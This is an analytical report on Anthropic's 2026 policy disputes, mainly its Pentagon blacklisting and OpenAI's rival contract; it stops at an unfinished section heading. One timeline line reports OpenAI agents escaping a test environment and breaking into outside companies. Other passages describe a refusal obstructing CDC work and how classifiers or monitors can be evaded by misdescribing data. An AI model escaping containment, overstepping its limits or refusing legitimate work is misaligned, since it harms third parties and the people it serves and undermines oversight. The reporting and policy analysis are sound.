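# Why Anthropic Stood Apart in the AI Policy Disputes of 2026, and How It Stayed the Most Valuable Startup

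## What does it mean to say that Anthropic stood alone in 2026?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops artificial intelligence and sells it under the name Claude. In the last days of July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* described it as both the world's most valuable startup and the most isolated leader in AI. On 29 July, The Next Web's *Anthropic is alone in every AI policy fight. It’s winning anyway* gave nearly the same description and said explicitly that the company's value and isolation were connected.

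Axios described Anthropic as isolated in nearly every major policy fight of the year. The company declined to sign an open letter, led by Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, that urged Washington not to restrict AI models that anyone can download. The Pentagon blacklisted it after a dispute over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic also pushed harder for regulation than any other lab, backing state AI laws and proposing a regulator that would screen advanced models much as the Federal Aviation Administration screens aircraft. Yet when the White House raised a security flaw in Anthropic's own models, the company disputed how serious it was, and the government responded with export controls that took two of them offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic also accused Chinese labs of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Critics found the accusation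 awkward because Anthropic had just paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

Both articles end by saying that the caution and refusal to bend that isolated Anthropic also contributed to its lead. Axios says these qualities "helped establish" the lead, which leaves room for other causes, while The Next Web says they "built" it. Neither outlet names a customer who chose Claude, or an investor who bought shares, because of a stand that Anthropic took. Their evidence is that its models ranked at the top of most independent benchmarks, that businesses kept paying premium prices, and that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, more than OpenAI. This is good evidence that the fights had not ruined Anthropic, but it is much harder to establish whether they helped.

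### The company and its rivals

Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that demand from business customers has driven the company's growth. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to a stated public purpose alongside its duties to shareholders. Anthropic (2026) gives its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

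To say that Anthropic stood alone in 2026 is to compare it with the other American frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. There are only about five, including Anthropic. Its chief competitor is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is run by Sam Altman, and Google is also a close competitor. The list usually includes Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, as well. Nvidia and Microsoft matter here mostly as suppliers, investors and signatories of letters. The comparison leaves out Chinese labs, although they had a large part in the disputes. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the July letter was prompted by the release of Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model that came close to American performance at a fraction of the cost.

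### Selling access and publishing weights

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights. Customers send requests over the internet, and the model replies from servers that the developer controls or rents. The developer can therefore charge for each use, block some kinds of request, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether. Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using them. Enforcing a nationality rule on a shared cloud service was impractical, so the company switched both off worldwide, as The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* recounts.

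The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. Anyone may download them, run the model on their own machines for the cost of the computing, and retrain it for their own purposes. Users gain control over their data and need not worry that a supplier will raise prices or cut them off. But no one can recall the weights, and the developer has no practical way to see what people do with their copies. The two camps of July 2026 agreed about this loss of control but disagreed about what follows from it. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that released weights pass beyond the developer's control, and Amodei made the same point in the post that Anthropic published in reply.

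A developer can also sell a closed model through gated access, offering it only to organisations it has vetted. Anthropic does this in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early use of its cybersecurity models to find and fix flaws while Anthropic keeps the weights.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all depend on selling closed models, and Axios wrote that the letter left Anthropic alone in defending that business model. The Next Web retold this as Anthropic defending tighter controls on the business model, which is nearly the opposite. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models but made no commitments of their own, so OpenAI and Google could sign and still keep their best weights private.

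### From the Pentagon agreement to the stock market

- July 2025: The Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million; Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards of the same size, according to Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*.
- January 2026: Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told it to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of the later court opinion.
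- 24 February: Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept such a clause.
- 26 February: Anthropic refused.
- 27 February: OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks, hours after the Pentagon banned Anthropic, as Semafor reported.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets it exclude a supplier.
- 7 April: Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, an event that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) credits with drawing the White House into overseeing releases.
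- 28 May: Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at the $965 billion valuation, as Anthropic (2026) records.
- 4 June: Anthropic called for a mechanism that could pause AI development worldwide, the first frontier lab to do so.
- 9 June: Anthropic launched Fable 5.
- 12 June: The US government issued the order on foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies.
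- 24 July: Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and other companies published the open-weights letter; OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the following weekend.
- 27 July: Amodei published his reply and did not sign.
- 28 July: More than a thousand AI workers published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for tools that could slow AI development.
- 25 September: A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported; the vote was 2–1.
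- 13 October: Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, a request that Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, covered the next day.
- 18 November: Anthropic priced its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, at $83 a share.
- 19 November: The shares ended their first day of trading at $97, according to Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*.
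- 20 November: The petition for a rehearing was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it.
- 4 December: EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) put OpenAI's latest target for its own private valuation at $1.25 trillion, a figure from a minor outlet.

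Since 19 November, Anthropic has no longer been a startup in the usual sense of a young private company. Reports of its valuation differ. Oreskovic reported $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, while Bhuiyan reported $1.3 trillion at $97 a share, so they must have used different share counts, roughly 18 billion and 13 billion. By either figure, the company was worth more than in May.

### Three claims that need separate tests

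The argument in the two articles runs together three claims:

1. Anthropic took positions that its rivals did not take.
2. Those positions isolated it.
3. They also helped its business.

Each of these could be true without the others. A company can keep its allies despite holding unusual views, or lose them because of how it argues for ordinary ones. It can also grow very fast for reasons unrelated to its views or alliances.

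Testing whether the companies' positions differed means comparing what each wrote into its contracts, what it signed and what it asked of lawmakers. At first look, the gaps are narrower than the headlines suggest. When Altman announced OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, he said that OpenAI also prohibits domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon had accepted those principles, Semafor reported. If the agreement's terms match his description, the two companies differed less over the limits than over how to secure them. On open weights, Amodei wrote that he agreed with much of the letter and that Anthropic had never advocated a ban.

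Both articles acknowledge the 28 July petition as the exception to Anthropic's isolation, which The Next Web says "is not total". Amodei signed the petition, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. Many others thus shared what Axios calls Anthropic's top concern, that frontier AI is moving faster than anyone can safely control.

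Anthropic was plainly at odds with the Pentagon's leadership, but it had support elsewhere. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that hundreds of employees at the two companies had urged their own employers to stand with Anthropic in that dispute. About 100 cybersecurity leaders also asked the government to reverse the June order. Whatever the July letter did to Anthropic's standing in Silicon Valley, it did not stop two of its most important signatories from investing. Google and Nvidia, whose chief executive had led the letter, were among seven partners that agreed in November to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's stock.

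The dates make it harder to show that Anthropic's positions caused its isolation. On Friday 24 July, OpenAI and Google had not signed the open-weights letter either. By Monday they had, leaving Anthropic alone even though its view had not changed. The June export controls are also mixed evidence, since Nolan reported that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. Anthropic's manner may also have contributed. Axios observes that style and posture matter as much as policy in these disputes, and that Anthropic is more willing than OpenAI to be openly confrontational, even where their positions are close.

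The commercial claim depends on Anthropic's "refusal to bend", a description that is only partly accurate. In the week of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic announced that it would soften the central commitment of its safety framework, because a pledge that bound only one company would not survive among rivals without such constraints. *The race to catch Claude* (Axios, 2026) called this a remarkable reversal. Anthropic had also loosened its terms for national security customers before the Pentagon dispute reached its peak. Even when it refused the final demand, it offered to keep serving the military with two safeguards in place, according to its statement. Any commercial benefit from refusing to bend would therefore have to come from the few points on which Anthropic held firm.

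The timing narrows the commercial claim further. Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, in a round that Axios reported before the Pentagon's deadline expired. The $965 billion valuation came after the blacklisting but before the June shutdown and the July letter, so those two fights cannot have contributed to it. The Pentagon dispute could have, if it made customers or staff trust the company more. Showing that would require evidence that people chose Anthropic for its stand and would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The obvious rival explanation is that Claude was very good, and this better fits Axios's report that business customers kept paying premium prices "despite the backlash over cost and restrictions".

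## What did Anthropic refuse the Pentagon, and why did the talks fail?

The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, a supplier with a Top Secret clearance, in February 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the events that led to the blacklisting. A federal judge issued it on 27 August in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits and ruled for the company on nearly every claim. A month later, a federal appeals court sided with the government over a parallel designation, so the judge's conclusions about motive are open to argument. The facts that the government did not dispute are more certain, and they cover most of what happened.

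### A supplier in good standing

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security customers and delivered through its partners' platforms. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency granted the company Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The $200 million agreement followed in July 2025, and in August Anthropic agreed with the government's purchasing agency to offer Claude Gov to all three branches. Outside the later talks about restrictions, Anthropic received only praise from its government customers for Claude's performance.

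The two restrictions were in force throughout as part of Anthropic's usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do with Claude. The Pentagon's version was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some kinds of intelligence collection. It never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

These limits existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic hands a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it cannot see what users type, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. If a military unit had used Claude to track Americans en masse, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from the press and could have done little except complain of a breach of contract.

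Fortune (2026) reported during the dispute that Anthropic also enforced the limits through safeguards built into its models, but the undisputed evidence in court was that Anthropic could not enforce the usage policy by technical means. Training does affect what a model will agree to do, and Anthropic described Claude Gov only as "less prone" to refuse requests than the civilian version. But any tendency to refuse is already present when the Pentagon and its cloud providers test the model before delivery, and Anthropic cannot add one during an operation.

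### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the demand at first applied to GenAI.mil and then to every existing and future deployment. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of the restrictions.

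Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. He had taken over its AI work in August, and he told Pirate Wires (2026) that he was astonished to find 25 pages of terms in Anthropic's contract. He said one of them prohibited using Claude to plan kinetic strikes, such as missile or bomb attacks. Michael thought such a contract was suited to an insurance company. His complaint was fair, since militaries routinely plan strikes. But if Anthropic held out on only two restrictions, it must have been ready to give up the ban on planning strikes.

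Michael then tested what remained with hypothetical cases. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a base while its troops are asleep. There are too many for people to shoot down, but an AI system could destroy them with a laser. Michael said Anthropic's team granted an exception. In another, hypersonic missiles are 90 seconds away and no human can react in time. Michael said Anthropic answered that this might be an exception too, but that he should call each time he needed one.

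In *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Albergotti (2026) dated the missile exchange to early December and reported that Amodei's answer had outraged Michael. Anthropic called Michael's version "patently false", and Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm his account. Missile defence was not the obstacle by the end of the talks. On 25 February NBC News reported, in a story Anthropic cites in its complaint, that the company would let the military use its systems for that purpose.

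Michael concluded from the exchange that he could not predict every exception a department of three million people might need. With any list of forbidden uses, someone has to decide the cases that nobody foresaw. As Michael understood Anthropic's terms, Anthropic would decide them. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon and its lawyers would decide, subject to Congress and the courts.

From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Michael argued these points by email and traded draft contract language. The emails became public at the end of June, and Constantin, who covered them in *Anthropic* (2026), found Amodei's position consistent throughout. The tone was courteous. On 15 January, Amodei wrote that his proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. He offered more than once to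 help the Pentagon switch suppliers if Anthropic was the wrong one.

By then the Pentagon's negotiating position had become policy. On 9 January Hegseth signed a strategy memorandum that requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. According to Defense One (2026), this meant that a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that governs military force in general, not a higher one.

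The memorandum covered every AI supplier, so it is poor evidence that Hegseth was singling Anthropic out in January. But it did make compromise harder, because any exception Michael granted Anthropic would now depart from Hegseth's written order.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two restrictions, and they have different implications.

Anthropic argued that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but powerful AI can assemble them into a full picture of a person's life, automatically and for a whole population. Anthropic argued in its complaint that nobody could have imagined surveillance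 at such speed and scale when Congress wrote the existing rules. A promise to stay within the law therefore does not protect against the surveillance Anthropic feared, because much of it may be legal.

Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Anthropic's concerns were partly practical. It worried that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended, and that errors would multiply with the scale of the work.

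Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models were not reliable enough to run them. He defined these as weapons that select and engage targets without any human involvement. He called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But Anthropic had neither trained nor tested Claude to run such weapons. It had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve their reliability, and the Pentagon had not accepted. Amodei added that fully autonomous weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist, because they cannot be trusted to show the judgment of trained soldiers.

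Better models would therefore weaken the case for the weapons restriction, and might one day remove it, but they would strengthen the case for the surveillance restriction because they compile more complete profiles. Only a change in the law would resolve the concern about surveillance.

The weak point in the reliability argument is that the Pentagon tests models before deploying them and knows far more than Anthropic about combat, so it is unclear why the supplier should decide when a model is ready. Amodei's answer, in a CBS News interview quoted by Pirate Wires, was that "we are the ones who see this technology on the front line". This is a good reason for the Pentagon to listen to Anthropic, but a weaker reason for Anthropic to make the final decision. Still, a manufacturer may surely decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

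### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that in a democracy, elected officials and their appointees decide how the military fights, within laws that Congress writes and courts apply. This argument does not depend on any misconduct by Anthropic. Michael told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon would obey existing law on surveillance, security and democratic processes but would not let suppliers set its rules of operation. If the law on purchased data is out of date, Congress can change it. A company that adds the missing limits by contract is not accountable to voters, and another company with different values could impose quite different limits the same way. Amodei accepted much of this, acknowledging in his 26 February statement that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

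Anthropic could reply that refusing a sale is different from giving orders. The Pentagon was free to buy from someone else, as the district court stressed, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so. But that freedom was less useful while Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to press reports repeated in the complaint. One official told reporters that the department was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

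This dependence alarmed Michael. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in early January, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude, about the model's role in the raid. Michael said on a podcast that he suddenly imagined the software failing, or a guardrail or refusal stopping it, in the next such operation, with soldiers' lives at stake (Fortune, 2026). A cautious official could reasonably fear this without believing that Anthropic meant harm.

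Michael also denied that the Pentagon wanted either of the forbidden uses, and called the two issues "red herrings". He told Pirate Wires that surveillance of Americans was a matter for the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, and said "that's not our business". His other remarks make this hard to accept as it stands.

Michael did want autonomous weapons. His example was Golden Dome, a planned missile shield that would work partly from orbit, where no human could be in place to see, target and shoot within 90 seconds. Michael himself said Anthropic was amenable to this. On surveillance, he complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its system, SecurityWeek reported. That is close to what Amodei had described, the mass assembly of data that anyone can buy. Michael found the objection absurd from a company that buys databases and scrapes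 the internet. The charge of inconsistency has some force, but Anthropic, unlike the government, has no power to arrest the people whose data it collects.

The Pentagon wanted to use bulk data in ways that might have fallen under Anthropic's ban, though it probably had no plan to spy on the American public. The disagreement was therefore partly about what counts as mass surveillance.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

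Reports of the dispute reached the press in January. That month Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. The coverage focused on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the only two issues on which Anthropic was still refusing to agree. Michael found this narrow focus suspicious, and came to believe that Anthropic was leaking details of the talks to attract OpenAI's researchers and consumers who disliked President Trump. Pentagon officials were also talking to reporters. One told Axios in February that disentangling the military from Claude would be painful, and that the department would make Anthropic "pay a price" for it.

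Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government has not contested, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He said nothing about Claude being insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, its affiliates or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, and take Claude without the restrictions.

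Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. Those claims do conflict, but the threats worked together as bargaining tools because either one would have penalized Anthropic for refusing.

On 26 February Amodei publicly replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. He still hoped to keep the military as a customer, and he promised a smooth handover if the Pentagon chose another supplier. By the next day the Pentagon had called him a liar with a God complex, according to Fortune.

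At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for departments like the Pentagon to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that had tried to "strong-arm" the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with it. The government later conceded that no statute supported a ban that broad.

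Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Michael and Amodei apparently exchanged updated contract language, and on the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here." Michael hoped the new wording would work because he was running out of time. Anthropic received Hegseth's letter, dated 3 March, at 8:48 that evening.

### Michael's memorandum

Michael wrote the four-page rationale on 2 March, one working day after Hegseth had announced the designation. He argued that a manageable contract negotiation had grown in stages into an unacceptable threat. By his account, Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, then claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He said that it used the talks for publicity and became increasingly hostile in the press, and that its leaders finally questioned a military use of Claude during active operations.

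The first stage is true, but Anthropic had stated that position openly for two years while the Pentagon was granting it clearances. The other stages need closer examination.

**The approval role.** In a declaration of 24 March, Michael traced this claim to the meeting of 4 December, where he said Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call in real time for an exception to a red line. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy. If Anthropic made the offer as Michael remembers it, the two sides could in good faith have seen it in opposite ways. Anthropic could have seen it as loosening a ban, while an official who recognised no limit except the law could have seen a compulsory call as a new permission to obtain. Michael's fear of the call is understandable, because 90 seconds is too little time to reach a chief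 executive, but a standing exception for missile defence would have resolved it.

**The questioned operation.** Michael's declaration of 17 March attributed this to a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, which fits what he said in interviews about the Maduro raid and Palantir. He told Pirate Wires that the executive was seeking classified information and had implied that Anthropic might withdraw its software. Anthropic called this false and said that it had raised nothing with partners outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". The official record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, law and morality, or something else. It contains no sign that Anthropic tried to stop anything, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that he did not object to the use. Michael wrote in the memorandum that Anthropic's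 existing terms "clearly permitted" it. That is hard to reconcile with his complaint that those terms had forbidden planning strikes, since the raid included strikes, although he may have been referring to different contracts.

The most serious warning in the memorandum was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would do this. In his second declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in future updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were telling the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They could hardly argue otherwise, because deployed Claude models do not change and Anthropic cannot access them. An update means replacing the whole model after new testing, at a time the Pentagon chooses.

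The remaining concern was that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a new model before delivering it. Nobody can rule that out completely for a system as opaque as a large AI model. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, and it offered no evidence that its own tests would miss such a flaw. Its lawyers also cited an incident in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The incident is evidence that a model's refusals can obstruct legitimate government work, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

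This left the government relying on trust, and above all on how Anthropic behaved in the press. The judge inferred that officials had punished the company for criticising them.

### How close was a deal?

Both sides had made concessions by March. Anthropic had dropped most of its restrictions and, by Michael's account, accepted automated defence against drones and missiles. Michael said he had no interest in mass surveillance. They still disagreed about who would decide cases that nobody had foreseen. Each side had a respectable argument, and the disagreement was serious but not necessarily fatal to the talks. Michael wrote that they were "very close", which suggests he thought they could find wording to resolve it.

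The email is limited evidence because the court order does not reproduce the draft. It is unclear which side had changed its position, or whether Michael was just hoping that Anthropic would give way now that it had been punished. The judge read the record as showing that the government negotiated a contract quietly while retaliating publicly. The government argued that its willingness to keep talking showed that it was not retaliating for speech. On either reading, it is hard to see how the official who had just called Anthropic a hostile party, capable of subverting weapons systems, could have been ready to sign a new contract with it.

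The talks most likely failed because the public quarrel ruled out an agreement that the disputed terms had already made difficult. Hegseth had declared on 27 February that his decision was final, and Trump had said that the government would never do business with Anthropic again. Michael could have signed a deal only if both men had backed down in public.

Within hours of the posts on 27 February, Amodei wrote to his staff that the Pentagon and OpenAI were telling "straight up lies" about their new agreement, and that its safeguards were "safety theater". The message leaked on 4 March, the day of Michael's hopeful email. Hegseth had signed the designation the day before, so the leak cannot have caused it, but it may have ended the chance of reversing it. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised on 5 March for the tone of the message and described recent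 conversations with the department as productive. Michael responded on X that there was no active negotiation with Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported on 6 March. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

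## What did other AI companies agree to with the Pentagon?

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day the Pentagon banned Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had told his staff the day before that OpenAI would push for the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons as Anthropic, and that he publicly backed Anthropic only hours before he announced the deal. OpenAI said it had won the limits that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic. The published parts of the contract show that the limits were not the same at first, although OpenAI narrowed the gap within days.

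### What OpenAI published

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI named three red lines, which ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. It claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. But the main contract clauses, which OpenAI quoted, are weaker than the red lines.

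The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", the permission Anthropic had refused to give. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". On its own, this clause adds very little to the existing rules, because it applies only where they already require human control. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own directive requires only that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

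The original wording on surveillance had a similar weakness. It required the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, and with the laws and orders governing intelligence work. It also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". But it left room for the practice that worried Amodei most, which was buying and analysing commercial data about Americans in bulk. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the government has often claimed this is lawful.

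OpenAI said the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so that a later government could not loosen the limits by changing the rules. The published text supports this only in part. It gives a date for the weapons directive, January 2023, but in a sentence about testing systems before deployment, and the clause on human control refers to law and policy without a date. The full contract might show whether OpenAI is right, but neither side has published it.

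OpenAI relied at least as much on technical safeguards. Its models would run only in the cloud and never on "edge devices", such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI would operate its own "safety stack", including classifiers, programs that screen for forbidden uses. Employees with security clearances would stay involved. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, so a cloud-only model could not power one. This argument is reasonable for a drone that may lose its connection, but less convincing for a system with reliable links, such as a missile shield, where a model on a server could in principle choose targets for weapons elsewhere.

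Even so, OpenAI said it would be able to "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, whereas Anthropic had never been able to see what military users asked Claude to do. Outsiders cannot judge how well OpenAI's oversight works. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of contract papers the outlet obtained by suing the government. They include a version of OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February, in which the government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section. The same version lets OpenAI send engineers to combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings" to help staff use the system. Those engineers might notice misuse, but the readable text does not assign them to look for it.

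OpenAI also announced the safeguards before they were finished. Connie LaRossa, who leads the company's US national security policy, said on 4 March that their terms "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. OpenAI and the Pentagon had three months to settle open questions, including the technical mechanisms.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract version that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that OpenAI agreed on 6 February to a contract version with the same number. OpenAI says the wording came from a draft and that the company rejected it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document with that wording was the signed contract, but retracted this hours later, after The Intercept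 had contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon now says the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. The 27 February version has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its text, so the public record doesn't show who is right. OpenAI's account does confirm that the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

### The amendment

The agreement drew immediate criticism, some of it from OpenAI's own employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman went back to Michael, and that by 3 March the two sides had agreed on stronger wording but had not formally signed it. In a memo he shared on social media, Altman said the company "shouldn't have rushed" the deal out on a Friday. He said OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute, but that the result "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Fortune (2026).

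Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, which includes deliberately tracking or monitoring them with personal information bought from commercial sources. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

This was a real improvement. The clause on purchased data appears to forbid something the government considers legal, and the exclusion of the intelligence agencies keeps the system away from the offices most likely to do such work. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are still a weakness. An analyst studying foreign suspects may also collect a great deal of information about Americans, which intelligence lawyers call incidental collection, and it is unclear whether the clause covers that. A government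 lawyer could also argue that the opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", means the clause bans only what the law already bans.

### Amodei's memo

Amodei wrote his leaked memo on 27 February, before the amendment. The 1,600-word memo went to more than 2,000 employees. In it, he called safeguards like OpenAI's "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use.

His technical argument was stronger than the insult. A model cannot determine whether a human will review its answer before a weapon fires, whether the records it is given describe Americans or foreigners, or whether the owners of those records consented to the analysis. Someone who wants a forbidden answer may only have to misdescribe the data. These are serious objections to relying on refusals and classifiers. They apply less to human staff who know what a project is for, but the published material does not show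 how much OpenAI's cleared employees can see.

OpenAI had made the opposite criticism, complaining in its post that other labs had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. This was a fair description of Anthropic's position. Each company had found the weak point in the other's approach, since a supplier gets limited use from a contractual ban if it cannot detect a breach, or from a monitoring system if the contract permits most of what the system detects.

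Amodei also wrote in the memo that near the end of the talks, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if Anthropic deleted one phrase, about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He found this very suspicious, because the phrase described exactly the use that worried Anthropic most. Three days later OpenAI announced a clause that also covers purchased data. If Amodei's account is right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something close to what it had just refused Anthropic. The difference in wording may still matter, since a ban on analysing bulk data would be broader than a ban on deliberately tracking Americans with it. The Pentagon's situation had also changed, because it had just expelled the supplier of the only frontier model on its classified systems and badly needed to keep the replacement.

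The rest of the memo was more personal. Amodei accused Altman of undercutting public support for Anthropic so that the administration could punish it more easily. He partly blamed the government's hostility on Anthropic's failure to donate to Trump or offer "dictator-style praise", as he said Altman had. He also called OpenAI's employees "sort of a gullible bunch", which was rude and unwise, because some of them had just signed a letter supporting his position. Nolan reported that the memo annoyed people who had sympathised with Anthropic.

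Altman replied indirectly, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. OpenAI opposed the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and LaRossa said the company was working to have it removed. It had also asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every lab. These actions are hard to reconcile with a plan to get Anthropic punished, though they don't prove that Altman's motives were generous.

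Amodei apologised for the memo's tone, said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views", and called it an out-of-date assessment. He did not say which of its claims he no longer believed, and he did not address the technical argument.

### Google and the agreements of 1 May

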